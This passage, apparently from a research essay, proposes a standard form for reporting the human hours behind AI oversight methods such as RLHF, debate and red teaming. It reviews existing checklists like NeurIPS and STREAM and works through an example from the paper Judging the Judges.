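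Judges would decide whether AI-written code changes contain a security hole. The researchers would know the right answers because they would have planted holes in half of the changes. Some judges would work alone, some would question a single AI adviser, and some would read a debate. The researchers would test each method with time limits of 3, 9 and 27 minutes per judgement, including any waiting. They would draw all judges from the same pool, train them equally, assign them to methods at random and keep their sessions equally long. They would publish their predictions before running the experiment.

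Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 85% accuracy takes about 900 judgements per method at each time limit. Those judgements would take 45, 135 and 405 hours at the three limits, or 585 hours per method and 1,755 hours for all three methods. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, the judging would cost about $61,000. That excludes training, the planted holes and the researchers' own time, and the sample would have to be larger if judgements by the same person resemble one another.

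If debate came first at all three limits, leaving out the judging time probably wouldn't have misled anyone within that range. If working alone won at 27 minutes and debate won at 3, a paper that didn't report the time could favour either method, depending on the limit it used. One task could prove that such reversals happen, but learning whether they are common would take perhaps ten varied tasks. Testing the premise for RLHF would need a similar design that varied hours of labelling instead of minutes per judgement.

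An easier first step would be to use existing records. Labelling software usually stores the time of each judgement, so researchers could estimate how many hours of human work each method took in their past comparisons and publish the estimates. Anyone could then apply the break-even test to the rankings from those comparisons and count how many fail.

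## A reporting standard for oversight cost

If researchers had published their hours of human work with their scores, they wouldn't have to reconstruct those hours from old records. Conferences already require something similar for computing. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects any paper submitted without its checklist, which includes an item on computing. Under its guidelines, authors should state the type of processor, the computing used for each run and an estimated total. They should also disclose whether the whole project took more computing than the reported experiments, for example because some runs failed. The checklist has no equivalent item for human work.

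### What existing forms cover

The NeurIPS checklist has an item for papers that used crowdworkers or human participants. Authors state whether they have included the instructions, screenshots and details about pay, and the guidelines include a reminder to pay at least the minimum wage. This item is mainly about treating people fairly, so an author can answer "yes" without stating how long anyone worked.

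An earlier version of the NeurIPS guidelines was more useful for measuring cost, perhaps unintentionally. It asked for the estimated hourly wage and the total paid to participants, and dividing the total by the wage gives the paid hours. For example, a project that spent $3,600 at $15 an hour paid for 240 hours of work. The 2026 guidelines ask only for "details about compensation", which an author could provide by reporting the hourly wage alone.

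Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", and "N/A" can mean either that the question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. A team that used no human labour and a team that lost track of 2,000 hours could therefore both answer "N/A". The 2026 template asks for a sentence or two of justification, which may clear this up, but "no" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection.

ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, which language-processing conferences use, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. The NeurIPS checklist drew on datasheets for datasets and model cards, which are formats for documenting data and models (NeurIPS, 2021).

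*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for experiments in which people assess the output of language systems. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reprints 20 of its questions. They cover the evaluators' training and background, and how free evaluators are to choose when and how quickly they work, but none asks how many hours the evaluation took. *Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends a minimum set of details to report for every labelling task, which includes the number of annotators and their training, expertise and pay, but not the time they spent.

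*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the best existing template. It proposes a standard for how AI developers report benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Developers who compare a model with people must at least state how many people took part, their qualifications and how much time they had. For full credit, they must also state how long a typical question took and how they motivated the participants.

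McCaslin and colleagues supply sample texts about an imaginary model. In one, 15 experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses, have 8 hours for the test and spend an average of 7.5 minutes per question. In another, a team spends 240 person-hours on ways around the model's safeguards, and 12 more on one test. Each sample is only a paragraph, so such disclosures can be short. But the standard doesn't require a total of human hours or the time spent on pilots.

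The EU's AI Act calls for human oversight, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) points out that neither the Act nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI clearly defines what this requires. The paper warns that some companies may include a person only as a formality. A company could truthfully say that a person approves every decision, whether that person has six seconds or six minutes for each one.

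| Form | What it covers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | Instructions; details about pay | Hours, skill, session length |
| NeurIPS checklist, earlier version | Instructions; hourly wage and total pay | Unpaid hours, skill, session length |
| *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, 20 reprinted questions | Type, training and background of evaluators; control over pace | Hours, pay |
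| *Who Annotates in NLP?*, recommended minimum | Recruitment, headcount, items, training, expertise, pay | Hours, session length |
| STREAM, for human comparisons | People, qualifications, time allowed; for full credit, time spent and incentives | Total hours, pilots |

### A proposed short form

We propose the short form below. No conference or regulator has adopted it. Authors would fill in one copy for each method they compare, including the baselines.

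| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| People | How many people did the work, including authors |
| Hours by skill level | Hours of judging and checking for each group, with the group's credentials, training, selection test and measured accuracy |
| Judgements | How many people made, how many the researchers used, and how many people judged each item |
| Time per judgement | Mean and median, including waiting |
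| Fixed hours | Recruitment, training, instructions, pilots and abandoned versions |
| Pay | Hourly rate and total for each group, plus platform fees |
| Session length | Typical and longest session, and breaks |
| Type of labour | Which hours are research labour and which are operating labour, with a reason |

Each family of methods needs a few more fields:

- **RLHF:** the number of separate decisions behind the reported comparisons.
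- **AI feedback:** hours spent writing and revising principles or prompts, hours spent checking the model's judgements, and the number of human labels used in that check.
- **Safe reinforcement learning:** the number of observations a person watched, hours on watch, and hours in control of the agent.
- **Red teaming:** total hours including those of testers who found nothing, hours to the first success, the definition of success, and what the testers knew about the system.
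- **Debate:** the debaters' hours, the judge's waiting time, and the number of judges per question.

Comparisons should also give each method's score at two or more budgets, so readers can see roughly how much it gains from more human work.

For methods that learn from labels, the second score often takes no extra human time. Researchers with 10,000 labels can train again on a random 5,000. This doesn't halve the human time to report, because the fixed hours stay the same. If the full set took 100 hours of judging and 40 fixed hours, the half-size version would have taken 90 hours, not 70.

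### Rules for hard cases

Researchers should write "not recorded" when nobody recorded the time, and zero only when nobody did the work. Suppose a team logged 40 hours of labelling and 10 of checking but didn't time the training. It should report a total of "at least 50 hours" and mark training as "not recorded". This avoids the ambiguity of N/A on the NeurIPS checklist, which can mean either "not applicable" or "not available".

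An estimate should come with an interval and the method used to produce it. Timing a small sample is often enough, as long as the sample covers the whole project and not just the first items. Suppose a team times 50 of its 5,000 judgements, chosen at random, and finds a mean of 90 seconds with a standard deviation of 60. The 95% interval for the mean is about 73 to 107 seconds, so the estimated total is 125 hours, with an interval from 102 to 148.

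Measured times are much better than remembered ones. Lijo recommends against relying on self-reports for claims that AI saves time, and notes that software developers in an earlier experiment misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. A team that has only remembered times should say so and give a wide interval.

Pilots count, even if none of their labels reach the final dataset. So do judgements that researchers later discard for poor quality. Authors who label their own data should report those hours like anyone else's, even if they weren't paid extra for them.

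A paper should list reused labels on a separate line of its oversight report. A team that trains on a public preference dataset hasn't paid for any labelling, but its method still depends on the labelling others did. The team should name the dataset and state how many hours the labelling took, if the original researchers published that figure.

Researchers should report help from a model alongside the human hours, without converting it into hours. Lijo keeps money and minutes separate for a similar reason, because the exchange rate between them depends on who is asking. *Who Annotates in NLP?* recommends reporting the exact version of a model that labels data, its prompts and settings, and how the researchers checked its output. Readers also need to know whether people are correcting a model's drafts, because that is a different task from judging items unaided.

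### A paper that already lists its human hours

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, studied how well language models grade answers to trivia questions. They had nine models answer 400 questions each and compared the grades that model judges gave with those that people gave. An appendix lists the estimated cost of each experiment in three units. (API credits are payments for using OpenAI's models.)

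| Experiment | Human hours | GPU hours | API credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evaluations | 10 | 30 | $8 |
| Agreement between people | 9 | 2 | – |
| Error analysis | 5 | 1.5 | – |
| Guideline bias | 1 | 10 | $5 |
| Reference bias | 1 | 5 | $4 |
| Controlled responses | – | 15 | – |
| Leniency bias | – | 5 | $5 |
| Main benchmarks | – | 5 | $2 |
| Total for reported experiments | 26 | 73.5 | $24 |
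| Earlier experiments and trials | about 50 | about 120 | about $100 |

The last row matters most for planning because it shows that about two thirds of the human hours went into work that doesn't appear in the results. A team that budgeted from the reported experiments alone would have allowed 26 hours for a project that took about 76.

The table also shows that human work can be the largest expense even in a paper about replacing human judges. Assuming $15 an hour for people and $1.50 an hour for a GPU, the human work costs about $1,140, while computing and API credits cost about $410.

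Here is the proposed form for this paper. "Not found" doesn't mean zero, and it doesn't mean that the researchers kept no record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| People | Three per answer in the agreement test, one per answer in the main evaluation; total headcount not found |
| Hours by skill level | 26 for the reported experiments; skill level not found |
| Judgements | About 7,200 in the two largest experiments; number in the smaller ones not found |
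| Time per judgement | About 9 to 10 seconds, calculated from hours and judgements |
| Fixed hours | About 50 for earlier experiments and trials; time spent writing guidelines not found |
| Pay | Not found |
| Session length | Not found |
| Type of labour | Mostly research labour; the agreement test is partly operating labour |
| Human work behind AI feedback | Guidelines for human graders, which the researchers adapted into prompts for the model judges; hours not found |
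| Machine costs | About 194 GPU hours and $124, including earlier trials |

In the agreement test, three people each graded 1,200 answers, making 3,600 judgements in a total of 9 hours, or 9 seconds per judgement. In the main evaluation, one person graded each of 3,600 answers in a total of 10 hours, or 10 seconds per judgement. The close match is some evidence that the reported hours are about right, although it assumes that the researchers didn't reuse grades from one experiment in the other.

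A company that wanted a model to grade its own chatbot's answers wouldn't need to repeat most of these experiments. But it would need to measure how often people agree on its own questions to tell whether the model judge was good enough, so its version of the agreement test would be operating labour.

Even with the gaps, readers can use the form to answer practical questions. Thakur and colleagues say that cost kept them from using more than 400 questions. At 10 seconds per judgement, doubling the number would have added about 10 human hours to the main evaluation, plus more computing and probably more error analysis. Testing another model judge would have required no more human grading, because the human grades already existed.

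How much a gap in reporting matters depends on the task. The graders in the agreement test matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time, so their skill level probably made little difference. Leaving out skill level would be serious in a study of psychiatric advice. A missing session length is harder to dismiss, because someone who grades an answer every ten seconds could get bored quickly.

### Would another form be too much work?

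*Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists at least 47 existing documents with recommendations for evaluating AI systems or reporting the results. A separate document for oversight cost would probably go unread, so it would be better to add its fields to checklists that authors already complete.

Small projects could use a sentence instead of a table: "Two authors judged 600 answers in a total of five hours, in sessions of under an hour, after a one-hour pilot." This sentence covers five of the eight fields, and readers can calculate from it that each judgement took 30 seconds on average.

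The rule about two budgets can be much more expensive to follow. Retraining on half the labels takes only compute, but testing debate with twice the reading time requires new judges or new sessions. A university group that can't afford this should be allowed to report results at a single budget, as long as it doesn't claim that its method is better at other budgets.

### Secrets, privacy and honest figures

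Companies may object that publishing their labelling hours would reveal how they develop their models. Attackers could also use the time to first success in red teaming to identify the weakest safeguard. For sensitive details in general, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

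The independent body could confirm that the oversight hours fall within a range, such as 1,000 to 3,000. This is less useful than a public figure, because readers can't examine how the company counted, but a range is often enough for a break-even test. Companies can sometimes publish their total effort, though. Anthropic has published its estimate of red-teaming hours, and OpenAI has published the 700,000 GPU hours it used for automated attacks.

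Labellers have more at stake than companies do. In a team of three, a table of session lengths could reveal who worked late at night or took longest over each item. An employer could also use the figures to demand faster work, which would harm the labellers and probably the labels. Published forms should therefore give figures for groups, and combine groups that are too small to hide an individual. *Who Annotates in NLP?* similarly warns researchers against collecting demographic details when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

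This limits research on fatigue, which requires tracking each person's judgements over time. If the labellers consent, researchers could keep those records without names and share them only under an agreement that protects the labellers.

A standard would also give researchers a reason to adjust their figures in their own favour. A new labelling method looks better if it took fewer hours, so its developers may leave out time spent on pilot studies. Red teamers may be tempted to overstate their hours instead, because a search that finds no problems is more reassuring if it lasted longer.

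The overlap between fields makes some errors easy to spot. If a paper reports 3,000 judgements at an average of 90 seconds, the judging took 75 hours, so a reported total of 40 hours would need an explanation. Software could run such checks before a reviewer sees the paper. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant (2024)* describes a NeurIPS 2024 trial of a language-model assistant for the conference's checklist, and checking this arithmetic would be simpler. However, these checks cannot detect invented numbers that are consistent with each other.

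### Do checklists change anything?

The audit of language-processing papers found no substantial immediate improvement after the 2022 checklist, so a new form would probably not do much by itself.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria and found noticeable differences. This result is less discouraging than it may look. Developers wrote the reports before STREAM appeared in August 2025, and the paper also found that they could improve considerably by copying each other's best practices.

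A form with numeric questions may work better than one with yes-or-no questions. An author who has written one vague sentence about pay can truthfully tick "yes" beside a question about it, but answering "how many hours?" requires a figure or an admission that nobody recorded one. This is a guess about how authors would behave.

NeurIPS could test that guess. Its organisers already run randomised experiments to measure how well peer review works, according to the NeurIPS (2026) author handbook. They could give half of all authors the current question about human participants and the other half a version with fields for hours, pilots and sessions. Comparing the accepted papers would show whether the new version improved disclosure, and checking some of the reported hours against labelling logs would show whether they were accurate.

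### Who could enforce each part

Conferences are best placed to enforce the short form, since they can reject a paper that leaves it out. NeurIPS already asks authors for a separate report on computing, which is partly optional and plays no role in reviewing. Conferences could start with a similar report on human hours before requiring the short form. Authors would have less reason to understate their hours, because a high figure couldn't count against the paper, but reviewers wouldn't use the report to question an unfair comparison.

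Reviewers would have to judge whether the methods received comparable human work and whether the results cover more than one budget. These judgments take knowledge of the field, so a completeness check by conference staff or software can't replace them. Editors could ask for at least one reviewer who has run labelling or red-teaming projects.

Labelling platforms could make accurate reporting almost effortless by giving researchers a summary of hours, time per judgement and session lengths at the end of each project. Someone would still have to log work done outside a platform, such as writing principles or watching a robot.

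None of these groups controls the system cards that companies publish with new models. Independent testers could agree to test a model only if they may publish their hours, but a tester that insisted might lose access to the model. Regulators have more power. The EU could add the reporting of human hours to its code of practice, starting with red teaming, because readers can't interpret a negative red-teaming result without knowing how many hours went into it.

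*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) proposes that all developers report on the same set of indicators, so that companies can't choose what to disclose. It also proposes that governments consider collecting the reports in one database. Oversight hours would fit into such a system. A regulator could then see, for instance, whether a company had cut its hours of human red teaming from one model to the next, and ask why.
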